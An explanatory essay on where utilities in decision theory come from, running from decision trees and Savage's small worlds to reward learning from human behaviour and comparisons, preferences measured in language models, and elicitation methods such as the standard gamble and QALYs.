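A decision tree shows how later choices and chance events follow from a decision. We solve it by working backwards from the end points, taking the average at each chance event and the best option at each choice.

Suppose that when a device fails, the factory can either pay the refund or try a repair. A refund costs 500 in all, as before. A successful repair costs 200, but 40% of repaired devices fail again, and the factory then loses 1,000 through the repair, the refund and the loss of the customer. The calculation goes as follows:

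- Repair: 0.6 × (−200) + 0.4 × (−1,000) = −520
- Refund: −500
- Failed device: −500, because the refund is the better option
- Label 0 on a short-lived component: 0.7 × (−500) + 0.3 × 50 = −335
- Label 0 on a component with a 20% probability of being short-lived: 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × (−335) = −55

If better repairs reduce the chance of a second failure to 30%, the expected utility of a repair rises to −440. The factory should then repair failed devices, and −335 becomes −293. The decision threshold rises from 9.1% to about 9.8%. One new fact causes all these changes, while the values at the end points stay the same.

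The values of the end points need meaningful sizes as well as the right order. *Rational Decisions*, a set of AI course slides by Russell and Song, illustrates this with the values 0, 40, 20 and 30 and their squares. Suppose one option leads to 0 or 40 and another to 20 or 30, with equal probability in each case. The averages are 20 and 25, so the second option is better. Squaring the values keeps them in the same order but changes the averages to 800 and 650, so the first option is better. Under maximin, which compares only the worst results, the second option is better with either set of values.

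Russell and Song recommend that designers fix the utilities and let the program work out its behaviour. In a game, this can be as simple as giving +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. But even a chess program needs a value for a draw. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as 1/2, the program should choose a certain draw over a 40% chance of winning and a 60% chance of losing. In a tournament that awards three points for a win and one for a draw, it should take the risk, because the expected score is 1.2 points, compared with 1 for the draw. The organisers have to decide how much a draw is worth, because the rules of chess determine only which positions are draws.

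### Small worlds

The factory's tree could continue, because a lost customer may return after a year or warn other customers, and each of these events has further effects. The designer has to stop somewhere and enter a utility by hand.

Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, calls such a limited problem a "small world". In his example, a man named Jones can buy a sedan or a convertible for a thousand dollars, or keep the money. How good each result is for Jones depends on what happens later, even though all three look certain. The convertible is more fragile, and makes up for this only if he gets the long holiday he hopes for in a warm region. He will need the money if someone in his family falls ill, but he will be glad to have bought a car if prices rise sharply. Savage writes that "a small-world consequence is a grand-world act". The grand world is the complete problem of how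 to live, which Jones would in principle decide once and for all.

Savage adds that a cash prize is a chance to choose among many purchases. He suggests valuing it by the best of them, which is the same step as valuing a failed device by the better of refund and repair.

A utility that looks basic may therefore contain guesses about later events. The statistician Glenn Shafer develops this point into a criticism in *Savage Revisited* (1986) and other work. According to *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), Shafer argues that a buyer valuing a new car implicitly judges how likely it is that illness or the loss of a driving licence will prevent them from using it. *Savage Revisited* holds that people construct their preferences, and also the small worlds in which they state them. If people already had definite utilities, these implicit judgements might not matter. In Shafer's view,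 an expected utility calculation is an argument by analogy, which compares a real problem to a game of chance and may or may not convince.

The regress argument shows that every calculation starts from stipulated utilities, but not that these express anyone's deepest values. Savage says that perhaps nothing we treat as a consequence comes close to being a final result. The designer's −1,000 for a second failure is probably a rough estimate of an average, not a value that the factory holds for its own sake. It is still a stipulated utility if nobody has calculated it.

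The argument also doesn't determine where to start. *Intertheoretic utility comparison outcomes strategies and utilities* describes an agent making a single choice between an action that leads to a known world and one that could lead to any of a huge number of worlds. The agent needs only the utility of the known world and the expected utility of the gamble. Similarly, an experienced manager could enter −335 directly, without thinking about refunds.

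The boundary of the small world can also affect the probabilities that we infer from choices. *State-Dependent Utilities*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, shows this with prizes in two currencies whose exchange rate is uncertain. Suppose a foreign coin will be worth either 1 dollar or 3 dollars, and a trader who values only dollars considers both rates equally probable. The trader is indifferent between 300 coins paid only if the rate is low and 100 coins paid only if it is high, since each prize is worth 300 dollars and has the same chance of being paid. An observer who assumes that a coin always has the same value to the trader will conclude that the trader gives the high rate a probability of 75%. A 75% probability with constant utilities for coins explains the trader's choices between such prizes just as well as a 50% probability with constant utilities for dollars.

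Schervish and colleagues say that a difficulty Savage found with small worlds has the same source. Savage thought this difficulty was unlikely to mislead anyone, but he had no practical test to rule that out. He was more confident about ordinary lotteries, because the number on a ticket normally affects a person's life only through the prize. Binmore (2017) reports in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that Savage considered it "preposterous" to apply his theory outside a small world. A designer who wants to keep utilities and probabilities apart therefore has to decide which results have the same value in all circumstances.

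### Averaging over uncertain utilities

A designer who can't decide what the utilities are might treat them as unknown. *Utilities* recommends giving each candidate table a probability and using the average table, weighted by those probabilities. Dyrland and colleagues derive this from the expected utility rule by treating which table is right as one more uncertain fact. If that fact is independent of whether the component is short-lived, each label has the same expected utility as under the average table.

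Earlier, the factory's managers couldn't agree on whether a wrong label on a short-lived component costs 500, or 1,000 if the trouble to customers is included. If they give each figure a probability of 50%, the average cost is 750 and the threshold is 50/800, or 6.25%. They previously had no preference at a probability of 7%, but now they should choose label 1.

But the managers now need more inputs, because they have to supply both tables and a probability for each. If they were uncertain about the size of a refund, they could estimate the probabilities from sales records. It is less clear what it would mean to say there is a 50% probability that the trouble to customers matters, unless that question has a right answer.

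Averaging also requires a common scale. Suppose a designer gives a weight of 0.8 to one view of what matters and 0.2 to another:

| | Weight | Utility of A | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **View 1** | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| **View 2** | 0.2 | 0 | 10 |

The average utility is 0.8 for A and 2 for B, so B is better. Dividing the utilities of view 2 by 10 leaves its preferences unchanged, since the unit of utility is arbitrary, but it lowers B's average to 0.2, which makes A better. If view 2 gives B a utility of k, B is better when k is greater than 4. Neither view determines k, because each one only compares A and B by its own standards. The zero of each scale doesn't matter, because adding a constant to both utilities in a row changes both averages equally.

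Boutilier (2003) calls the average over possible utility functions "expected expected utility" and warns that decisions based on it depend on how each function is represented. A common response is to put all the functions on the same scale. *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* (2013) requires utility functions to have the same zero and unit before they are compared. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a methodological study applied to the choices of language models, sets the two ends of the scale by convention. This convention is harmless for describing one agent, but it can change the decision when several functions are averaged.

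The result of averaging the factory's two tables depends on how they are scaled. Averaging them in money gave a threshold of 6.25%. If the managers first rescale each table so that its worst result is 0 and its best is 1, an error on a short-lived component costs 1 under both tables. An error on a long-lived component costs 0.1 under the first table and 0.05 under the second, or 0.075 on average. The threshold is then 0.075/1.075, or about 7%. For a component with a probability of 6.5%, the average in money favours label 1 and the rescaled average favours label 0. Averaging in money assumes that a dollar matters equally under both tables, while rescaling assumes that the difference between the best and worst results matters equally. The managers have to choose between these assumptions.

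The same problem arises when researchers average the ratings of different people. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022), on how people judge computer-generated text, points out that people may use the same scale from 0 to 100 differently, with one giving only scores from 0 to 10 and another only scores from 90 to 100. Showing all raters the same examples of a correct and an incorrect answer, as is arguably possible in machine translation, might help by giving them shared end points.

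Averaging over the unknown scale as well does not solve the problem, because the result still depends on the choice of unit. Suppose k in the example is equally likely to be 1 or 10. In the units of view 1, the average of k is 5.5, so B's average utility is 0.2 × 5.5 = 1.1, which beats A's 0.8. In the units of view 2, B is always worth 1, and A is worth either 1 or 0.1 under view 1. A's average utility is then 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.44, which beats B's 0.2.

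### Revising all values together

Coherentists hold that we justify our values by how well they fit together, not by a chain with a fixed starting point, and that we may revise any of them. Aristotle reasons similarly when he tests his account of the good against common opinion, explaining that "with a true view all the data harmonize".

People do revise their values in this way. In *Utilities*, Porta Mana and Mæland advise anyone who finds their utilities inconsistent to reconsider the judgements behind them. *On rereading Savage* (2021) recounts that Savage made the choices that Allais had predicted, then corrected his preferences to agree with his axioms.

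But consistency leaves many possibilities open. Suppose a loss of 335 has a utility of 0 and a gain of 165 has a utility of 1, and the factory's manager rates a loss of 35 at 0.6 and a gain of 15 at 0.7. The loss of 35 should then be as good as a gamble with a 6/7 (86%) chance of gaining 15 and otherwise losing 335. If the manager says the chance would have to be 95%, the three judgements are inconsistent. The manager could make them consistent by lowering the 95% to 86%, raising the 0.6 to 0.665, or lowering the 0.7 to about 0.63. Consistency alone doesn't favour any of these changes.

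The manager's other judgements may rule out some of these changes, as a coherentist could point out, but a larger set of judgements has the same weakness. If we reverse every preference in a consistent set, so that losses are good and gains are bad, the set remains consistent. To reject the reversed set, the manager has to rely on preferring gains to losses. Coherentists can accept this by giving people's existing judgements some initial weight, but these judgements are then inputs that nobody derived.

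The objection does correct a misleading picture of the regress argument, since no particular utility has to be the starting point forever. A manager can revise a utility stipulated last year in the light of others. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) makes a related proposal about small worlds. Savage's ideal was a small world that already took further details into account, so that considering them explicitly would never change the decision. *Defeasible Decisions* treats such changes as normal and recommends enlarging the model over time. After a year of complaints, for example, the factory could add the trouble to customers to its table, and then switch to label 1 for components at 7%. The larger table would have changed the earlier decisions, but this doesn't by itself expose the factory to exploitation, since it never acts on both tables at once.

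### Discovering basic values

Moral realists hold that some things are good or bad regardless of what anyone thinks, and that we can find out which. If they are right, a basic utility may be something we discover, and the person who sets it can be mistaken.

Hume discusses an opponent of this kind, who believes that reason discovers moral relations as it discovers the truths of geometry. He asks which relation makes ingratitude wrong. If it is the contrast between one person's kindness and another's ill will, the same contrast exists when someone returns kindness for ill will, which we admire. He adds that a young tree may outgrow and kill the tree it came from, just as the emperor Nero killed his mother, but nobody blames the tree. A realist can answer that the two cases differ in a relevant way, because Nero knew what he was doing and the tree did not. But the realist still has to explain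 why that difference makes the killing wrong.

The effect on the regress argument depends on how we are supposed to discover basic values. If we recognise them directly, as we see colours, we still don't calculate them from other utilities, and someone still has to enter them into the system. If we could work them out from ordinary facts by reasoning, step 6 would be false, and a program could in principle do the same. The comparison with geometry does little to support this stronger view, because geometrical proofs start from axioms. No method for deriving values from facts is generally accepted, so for now a designer can't rely on one.

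If realism were true, it would also make sense for the managers to assign a probability to the claim that the trouble to customers matters, because there would be a fact for them to be uncertain about. They would still need a common scale to average the two tables, unless the facts about value also included one.

A utility that is not derived from others need not be arbitrary, even if realism is false. Aristotle thought we grasp some first principles by induction, some by perception and others through habit, and that we should state them with great care because so much depends on them. Hume's example of pain is convincing without proof. *Hume's Ethics* (2023) stresses that he was neither a moral sceptic nor an irrationalist, and that he gave reason a major role in determining moral principles. Experience can also give people grounds for a judgement, even without a calculation. For example,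 a manager who has spoken to customers with broken devices may better judge how much their trouble matters.

Saying how much worse one outcome is than another is harder to justify than saying which is worse. Almost everyone would agree that injuring a customer is worse than delivering a device late, but a factory that treats an injury as 1,000 times as bad would struggle to explain why it didn't choose 900.

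## What learning utilities from people leaves to be decided

A factory that can't justify the exact size of a utility could instead let a program learn utilities by watching people or asking them to compare results. If this worked without further value judgements, the regress argument would fail at its last step, because nobody would have to put in the utilities from which the calculations start.

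### Inferring rewards from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. A reward function gives a number to each step of behaviour, and the total serves as the utility. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the reverse problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They start from an expert's policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation, assume that it is optimal, and look for the reward function that it maximises. This can help when people find a task easier to demonstrate than to score.

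The main difficulty is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the extreme case of a reward of zero at every step, which makes every policy optimal and so fits whatever the expert does. Ng and Russell therefore suggest picking a reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible.

The ratio we infer depends on how we apply this suggestion. Suppose a worker in the factory gives label 0 to components with a 5% probability of being short-lived, and label 1 to components with a 20% probability. Mislabelling a short-lived component could then be from 4 to 19 times as bad as mislabelling a long-lived one. Suppose also that the worse error causes a loss of utility of at most 1. If we maximise the sum of the margins by which the worker's two choices beat the alternatives, the ratio is 4. If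 we maximise the smaller margin, it is 7. The factory's own ratio is 10.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for delivering a component to a shelf. We could instead give it 4 for picking the component up and 6 for delivering it, and subtract the 4 if it puts the component down on the way. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the robot's best behavior stays the same. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that changes of this kind, called potential shaping, never affect which policies are best.

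Other ambiguities do harm when the environment changes. The factory's −335 was the average of −500 if the device fails, which happens 70% of the time, and 50 if it doesn't. Even a program that somehow learned this average exactly from the workers' labels could not determine whether the two values were −500 and 50 or both −335. If a new device fails 90% of the time, the true average falls to −445 and the decision threshold falls from 9.1% to 7.6%. A program that had learned −335 for both cases would keep the old threshold and choose the wrong label at 8%.

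Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove a general version of this. When the probabilities of an action's results change, a reward function that fitted the old behaviour perfectly can give that action any average reward. The proof requires that rewards can depend on an action's result, as the factory's do. Watching people in several environments can reduce the problem.

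### Separating goals from mistakes

People also make mistakes, so a program that learns from them needs a model of how their behaviour relates to their goals. Most methods assume that people act optimally, or that they make random errors that become rarer as the stakes rise. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that real errors are often systematic. They argue that better psychology can improve these models but will never make them completely accurate. According to an experimental study they cite, a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred rewards, and a more accurate model reduces them.

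Could a program learn the goals and the mistakes together? Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's errors. Suppose a worker uses label 1 only when a short life is more likely than not. At least four explanations fit:

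- The worker thinks both errors are equally bad and makes no mistakes.
- The worker thinks errors on short-lived components are ten times as bad, but forgets this when labelling.
- The worker doesn't care about the components and follows a habit.
- The worker wants as many wrong labels as possible, but always picks the option that is worst by this standard.

These explanations predict the same label for every component, so further observation can't show which is right. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any behaviour if we choose a suitable planner, since one possible planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward. If a program tries to help the worker without assuming anything about the planner, then whatever it does, some reward function that fits the worker's behaviour makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

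When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour together generate it, so the simplest pair can't be much simpler than the behaviour. The explanation by habit needs little more than a description of the behaviour, so it is close to the simplest possible. The true explanation probably needs more, because it has to specify every bias and its strength. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of people whose offers for goods depend on irrelevant numbers they have just seen, an effect that is apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine.

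Simplicity also doesn't distinguish a reward function from its opposite, because reversing the sign of the rewards and making the planner choose the worst option instead of the best adds only two short instructions.

One step of this argument, that the true explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones, is a conjecture. Complexity also depends on the programming language used to measure it. Someone could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest, but only if they already knew that explanation. The result for opposite rewards doesn't depend on the conjecture and assumes only that the language can express a minus sign briefly.

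Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a program needs "normative assumptions", which it can't get from observation alone. Even a modest assumption, such as that people rarely choose what they consider worst, would rule out the possibility that the worker wants wrong labels. People constantly make assumptions like this about each other, and often agree about who has made a mistake. Asking the worker would also help, but the answer is one more piece of behaviour, and we have to assume it is honest and well informed.

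### Reward models trained on comparisons

Developers of language models often ask people which of two answers is better. They train a second program, the reward model, to predict these comparisons, and then train the language model to give answers with a high predicted reward. The usual link between comparisons and rewards is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(a rater prefers A to B) = exp(β × r(A)) / [exp(β × r(A)) + exp(β × r(B))]

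Here r is the reward and β measures how reliably raters choose the better answer. Taking the logarithm of the odds gives

r(A) − r(B) = ln[P / (1 − P)] / β

If 75% of comparisons favour A, the odds are 3 to 1. With β = 1, the gap in reward is ln 3, or about 1.10. If we assume raters are twice as noisy, β is 0.5 and the same comparisons give a gap of about 2.20.

Doubling every gap only changes the unit of reward. The assumption matters more if raters are noisier about some questions than about others. Suppose they also prefer B to a third answer, C, in 90% of comparisons. With β = 1 throughout, the gap between B and C is 2.20, twice the gap between A and B. Giving B every time is then better than giving A 60% of the time and C 40%. But if A and B are technical answers that raters find hard to compare, β might be 0.5 for that pair. The two gaps are then equal, and the mixture of A and C is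 better. We can't determine from the percentages alone which assumption is right.

Skalse and colleagues work out what each kind of data could determine if the supply were unlimited and the model of the rater were correct:

| Data | What they determine |
|---|---|
| Behaviour without errors | Which actions are best in each situation |
| Behaviour with errors that become rarer as they cost more | The average reward of each action, apart from potential shaping |
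| Comparisons without errors | In some environments, only the order of the results |
| Comparisons that follow the formula above, with known β | The reward of every possible step |
| Choices between gambles | The rewards, apart from their unit and potential shaping |

Comparisons with errors can therefore reveal more than comparisons without them. If every rater prefers A to B, we learn nothing about the size of the gap between their utilities. If only some do, a 75% majority indicates a smaller gap than a 90% majority. This advantage comes entirely from the assumed form of the errors, and Skalse and colleagues warn that it would not hold for many other kinds of error.

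### Choices about raters and training

Even with an accurate model of each rater, developers must still decide whose judgements should count and how to combine them. If 75% of comparisons favour A over B, every rater may pick A three times out of four, or three quarters of the raters may always pick A while the rest always pick B. If the developers don't record who made which comparison, the formula gives a utility gap of 1.10 in both cases.

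Now suppose that A makes three quarters of the raters better off by 1 and the rest worse off by 10. The average effect is 0.75 − 2.5 = −1.75, but the reward model still ranks A above B, because its ranking depends on how many raters prefer each option, not how strongly they prefer it. Using the average instead would again require a common scale.

Developers also decide how far training may move the language model from its starting point. They often subtract from the reward a penalty of λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model and the starting one. Under the best policy, each answer's probability is its starting probability times exp(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. If A and B start out equally likely, a reward gap of 1.10 in A's favour with λ = 1 makes A three times as likely as B. A gap of 2.20 makes it nine times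 as likely, so the assumed noise now affects behaviour even if it is the same for all questions. With a gap of 1.10 and λ = 0.1, A is 59,049 times as likely, and the model almost never gives B, even though a quarter of the comparisons favoured it.

The same choices arise in a proposal for much more powerful systems. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people can't describe their values adequately by rules, so a system should learn them statistically, by modelling people and averaging their values. A designer would still have to decide how to put these values on a common scale, and whether to give extra weight to those who are worst off, as some theories of justice require. The designer would also have to decide when to measure the values. If the system maximised the values people will have later, it could succeed by changing people so that they are easily pleased.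 Hibbard therefore wants it to judge results at one time by the values people hold at another.

He calls his design "collectivist and intrusive" and admits that it conflicts with his somewhat libertarian instincts. He accepts it because he thinks competition between powerful AI systems could be dangerous. That reason for choosing one way of learning values over another is itself partly a judgement about what matters.

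### Utilities measured in language models

Instead of asking people, a developer could ask a language model, which has already learned from a vast amount of human writing. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured the preferences of 23 models over 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. They described two outcomes at a time and asked the model which it would prefer. It could answer only "A" or "B", so it could not express a preferential gap. In most experiments they asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the outcomes.

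They then fitted a utility to each outcome. Their formula assumes that the utility varies randomly around a mean μ with a variance σ²:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))]

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. If the variances are equal for all outcomes, a 90% preference implies a gap 1.9 times as large as a 75% preference does. Under the Bradley–Terry formula the ratio is exactly 2, so the choice of formula makes little difference here.

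Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more consistent preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle. Utilities fitted to some of a model's choices also predicted its other choices more accurately for the largest models than for small ones. The researchers also asked the models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

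Some of the utilities were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o, a model made by OpenAI, treated about ten American lives as equal to one Japanese life. They got this exchange rate by fitting a curve of the form a × ln(N) + b to the utility of saving N lives in each country. The figure depends on their choice of curve, under which going from one life to two adds as much utility as going from a million to two million.

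The result also depends on how researchers interpret unclear answers. When GPT-4o had no strong preference between two outcomes, it often answered "A" regardless of which was listed first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet often answered "B". Mazeika and colleagues treat this as indifference, and support that interpretation by showing that utilities fit better after averaging over both orders. But a model that can't compare two outcomes might answer the same way. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) reports that a small Llama model always chose the first option, so its choices gave no information about trade-offs, whereas GPT-4o showed little or no order bias.

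Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities barely changed when they translated the questions, added typing errors or put the questions after long passages of computer code. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied something more relevant, the task the model was doing. They had five models make such choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and with no writing task. In a test with 50 outcomes, the broad order of the categories stayed the same, but the median shift in exchange rates was a factor of 2.47. A shift of that size would turn a rate of ten to one into about four to one or 25 to one. A developer who wanted to use these utilities would have to decide which context to take them from.

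Similar doubts apply to programs that use a language model to turn a person's description of their wishes into utilities. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests this with offers of items at various prices. It assumes only that an offer is worth the item's value in dollars, which can be any amount, minus its price, so raising the prices of two items by the same amount should never change which one is chosen. The models' judgements were inconsistent even under this assumption.

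### Whether a model uses its fitted utilities

Consistent answers to a questionnaire don't show that the same utilities guide a model's other behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the measurement on seven newer models and found that the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. In each prompt, they told the model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its text won a competition. The model had ranked that outcome either high or low, and other language models judged the texts without knowing which.

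The utilities did not appear to work as incentives for better writing. The text with the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could write better, since texts written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of the time. Their texts also became worse when winning would fund something harmful, so they weren't simply ignoring the sponsor.

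The experiment doesn't prove that the utilities have no effect on behaviour. A model might have treated the sponsor as fictional, or tried equally hard for every good cause. Zhou and Ackerman mention other work in which models' preferences did predict their advice on donations and the requests they refused. Mazeika and colleagues' open questions also provide some evidence of an effect, though naming a favourite painting is close to answering a questionnaire. For now, the fitted numbers are best understood as implicit utilities for a particular kind of question, and it is uncertain how much other behaviour they fit.

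The utilities used in training also differ from those of the trained model. The training process uses a reward model's explicit numbers to adjust the language model, but the finished language model produces answers without using them. Mazeika and colleagues therefore warn against confusing the reward model with the language model's own values.

### Adopting a learned utility

Even if a measurement of utilities is perfectly accurate, a developer must still decide whether to use the result. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's choices fitted a ratio that valued one Japanese life as highly as ten American ones. They saw this as a defect, and proposed replacing a model's utilities with those of a citizens' assembly, a group of people chosen at random to deliberate on public questions.

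In their test, a language model played the citizens. The researchers took profiles from United States census data and assigned each citizen to one of the two main parties with equal probability. Six citizens voted on each question, and the researchers trained a smaller model to match their vote shares, penalizing changes in its internal activity to preserve its other abilities. The smaller model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. This improvement shows that the training worked, but not that Americans are the right people to ask about lives in other countries, or that six simulated votes represent them well.

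A learned utility can still save a great deal of work. A program can use a few thousand comparisons to predict the reward of answers that no rater has seen, so nobody has to enter a number for each one. The second claim about utilities therefore needs a correction. People have to supply judgements of value, such as the raters' votes, and adopt a method for turning them into numbers, but they don't have to stipulate the basic numbers. Asking people which method they prefer still leaves someone to decide whom to ask and how to combine their responses.

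## How the first values are set in practice

The best-known way to obtain a person's utilities is the standard gamble. It follows the construction in von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof, but with a real person answering the questions.

### The standard gamble

*Utilities* describes the procedure in six steps:

1. List every possible result, meaning every combination of an option and an outcome.
2. Sort the results from best to worst. Some may tie.
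3. Give the best result a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0.
4. For each result in between, imagine a gamble that gives the best result with probability p and the worst result otherwise. Find the p at which the person wouldn't mind having to swap the result for the gamble, or the gamble for the result. This p is the utility of the result.
5. Check that the utilities follow the order from step 2.
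6. Take any three results and ask at what probability a gamble between the best and worst of them is as good as the middle one. The utility of the middle one should roughly equal the expected utility of that gamble.

If either check fails, the person should think again about the order and the gambles.

Suppose a patient with a painful hip can have an operation or live with the pain. The patient says that walking with pain is as good as a 90% chance of walking without pain and a 10% chance of death, so its utility is 0.9. The patient says that needing help to walk is as good as a 60% chance of walking without pain and a 40% chance of death, so its utility is 0.6.

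| Result | Utility | Probability with the operation | Probability without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Walks without pain** | 1 | 80% | 0% |
| **Walks with pain** | 0.9 | 12% | 100% |
| **Needs help to walk** | 0.6 | 6% | 0% |
| **Dies** | 0 | 2% | 0% |

The operation has an expected utility of 0.8 + 0.108 + 0.036 = 0.944, compared with 0.9 for living with the pain, so the patient should have the operation.

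For step 6, the patient compares walking with pain to a gamble between walking without pain and needing help. The earlier answers imply that the two should be equally good when the gamble has a 75% chance of walking without pain, since 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.9. If the patient says 84% instead, the implied utility of walking with pain is about 0.94, which is inconsistent with the earlier answers. The operation is still better at 0.94, but only by about 0.01.

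### How the answers depend on the question

A careful patient could still answer 84%. Many people give extra weight to certainty, as Allais's choices suggest, and one side of a standard gamble is certain. Under Buchak's rule with r(p) = p², a patient with utilities of 0.81 for walking with pain and 0.36 for needing help would answer 90%, 60% and 84%. Reading the first two answers as utilities would overstate how good both conditions are for this patient.

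The time trade-off avoids probabilities. A person judges how many years in full health would be as good as, say, ten years with the condition. If the answer is eight, the utility of the condition is 0.8. This assumes that the person cares equally about every year. Suppose each year with pain is 90% as good as a healthy one, but the person cares only half as much about years after the fifth. Ten years with pain are then as good as 8.5 healthy years, so the method gives 0.85 instead of 0.9.

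A third method, the visual analogue scale, asks people to mark a point on a line between the worst and best results. It is quick but doesn't require them to give anything up. In *Utilities as Random Variables*, Chajewska and Koller (2013) used data from 51 women at a prenatal clinic in San Francisco who had valued 22 outcomes by both this scale and the standard gamble. The two methods are known to give very different values, so Chajewska and Koller treated the two sets of answers as separate databases.

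The wording of the questions also affects the answers. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the choice was between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the certain programme. When the question described the same programmes by the number of deaths, only 22% chose the certain one, in which 400 people would die. An interviewer who describes some treatments by survival and others by mortality can therefore expect inconsistent utilities.

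People also get tired. Chajewska and Koller report that interviewers at the clinic covered about ten outcomes an hour, and that several practitioners found that inconsistent answers became much more likely after the first few questions.

### Weights for several attributes

One way to ask fewer questions is to value each attribute of a result separately and add up the values. If uᵢ is the score of attribute i, from 0 for its worst level to 1 for its best, the additive form is

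U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + …

The weights k are non-negative and add up to 1. *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models* (Ha and Haddawy, 2013) describes two kinds of question whose answers determine them.

Suppose a traveller cares about the quality of the diving and the length of the journey, which takes between 5 and 30 hours. The first kind of question is a standard gamble. If the traveller finds the best diving with a 30-hour journey as good as a 70% chance of the best on both and a 30% chance of the worst on both, diving has a weight of 0.7 and the journey 0.3. The second kind is a trade-off. If cutting the journey from 30 hours to 5 is as good as raising the diving score from 0 to 0.43, the journey's weight is 0.43 times that of diving. This agrees with the first answer, since 0.3 divided by 0.7 is about 0.43.

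A weight has no meaning without the range of its attribute. With a range of 25 hours and a weight of 0.3, each hour of travel lowers the utility by 0.012. If the planner adds destinations up to 55 hours away and keeps the same weights, each hour lowers it by 0.006, although the traveller's preferences haven't changed. To keep the same trade-off between diving and travel time, the weights would have to change to about 0.54 for diving and 0.46 for the journey. Saying that diving is "more than twice as important" is therefore not enough to set the weights.

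The additive form also fails when the value of one attribute depends on another. Suppose a booking program uses these utilities for a single day:

| | Hotel | No hotel |
|---|---|---|
| **Flight** | 100 | 0 |
| **No flight** | 10 | 20 |

With a hotel, the flight adds 90. Without one, it subtracts 20, because the traveller arrives with nowhere to sleep. No single value for the flight fits both cases. The program needs an extra term for having both:

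U = 20 − 20 × (flight) − 10 × (hotel) + 110 × (flight and hotel)

Each bracket is 1 if the traveller has the item and 0 otherwise. The extra term would be negative for two outings on the same day if the traveller would enjoy either one but not both.

Ha and Haddawy show that such dependence can reverse a decision. In their example, the overall utility is the product of two scores. If the scores rate a flight and a hotel, the first plan gives an equal chance of a perfect flight (score 1) with no hotel (score 0) and a perfect hotel with no flight. The second plan gives a 25% chance of each of those outcomes and a 50% chance of a flight and a hotel that both score 1/3. The first plan has the higher average score for both flights and hotels, 1/2 against 5/12, but its overall utility is always 0, while the second plan's averages 1/18.

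Extra terms can fix the formula, but with many attributes there may be a huge number of them. The prenatal study has only five attributes: the test, the baby's condition, a possible loss of the pregnancy, what the woman knows, and whether she can have another child. These combine into 108 outcomes, or 66 without the very unlikely ones. At ten outcomes an hour, valuing 66 would take more than six hours. The additive form would be much quicker, but *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* argues that it doesn't fit, because most women who have had a miscarriage would presumably like to conceive again, while we can't assume the same of women who haven't.

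### Official values for health and life

Public bodies often have to compare benefits to different people, and they use standard values to do so. In health care, a common unit is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. A year in full health counts as 1 and death as 0, and a year in a condition worse than death can count as below 0. The values for other conditions come from questions such as the standard gamble.

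For example, a drug that costs 20,000 dollars and raises a patient's health from 0.6 to 0.8 for five years adds 1 QALY, so it costs 20,000 dollars per QALY. An operation that costs 45,000 dollars and gives two more years of life at a health level of 0.75 adds 1.5 QALYs, so it costs 30,000 dollars per QALY. A health service with a limited budget would pay for the drug first.

Adding up years is another use of the additive form, with a controversial consequence. Suppose sighted people value a year of blindness at 0.6. Ten more years of life then count as 10 QALYs for a sighted person but only 6 for a blind person. Chajewska and Koller mention that people who have experienced a condition tend to value it more highly than people who only imagine it. If blind people put the value at 0.9, using their value would raise the benefit of ten more years of life for a blind person from 6 QALYs to 9, but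 lower the benefit of restoring someone's sight for ten years from 4 QALYs to 1.

Governments use the value of a statistical life to evaluate safety measures. According to *Utilities*, some set it at about 10 million dollars. Economists estimate it from what people accept or pay for small changes in risk, using wages in dangerous jobs or answers to surveys. Suppose workers accept an extra 1,000 dollars a year for an additional 1 in 10,000 risk of death that year. For every 10,000 such workers, one more dies each year on average and employers pay 10 million dollars more, so the estimated value of a statistical life is 10 million dollars.

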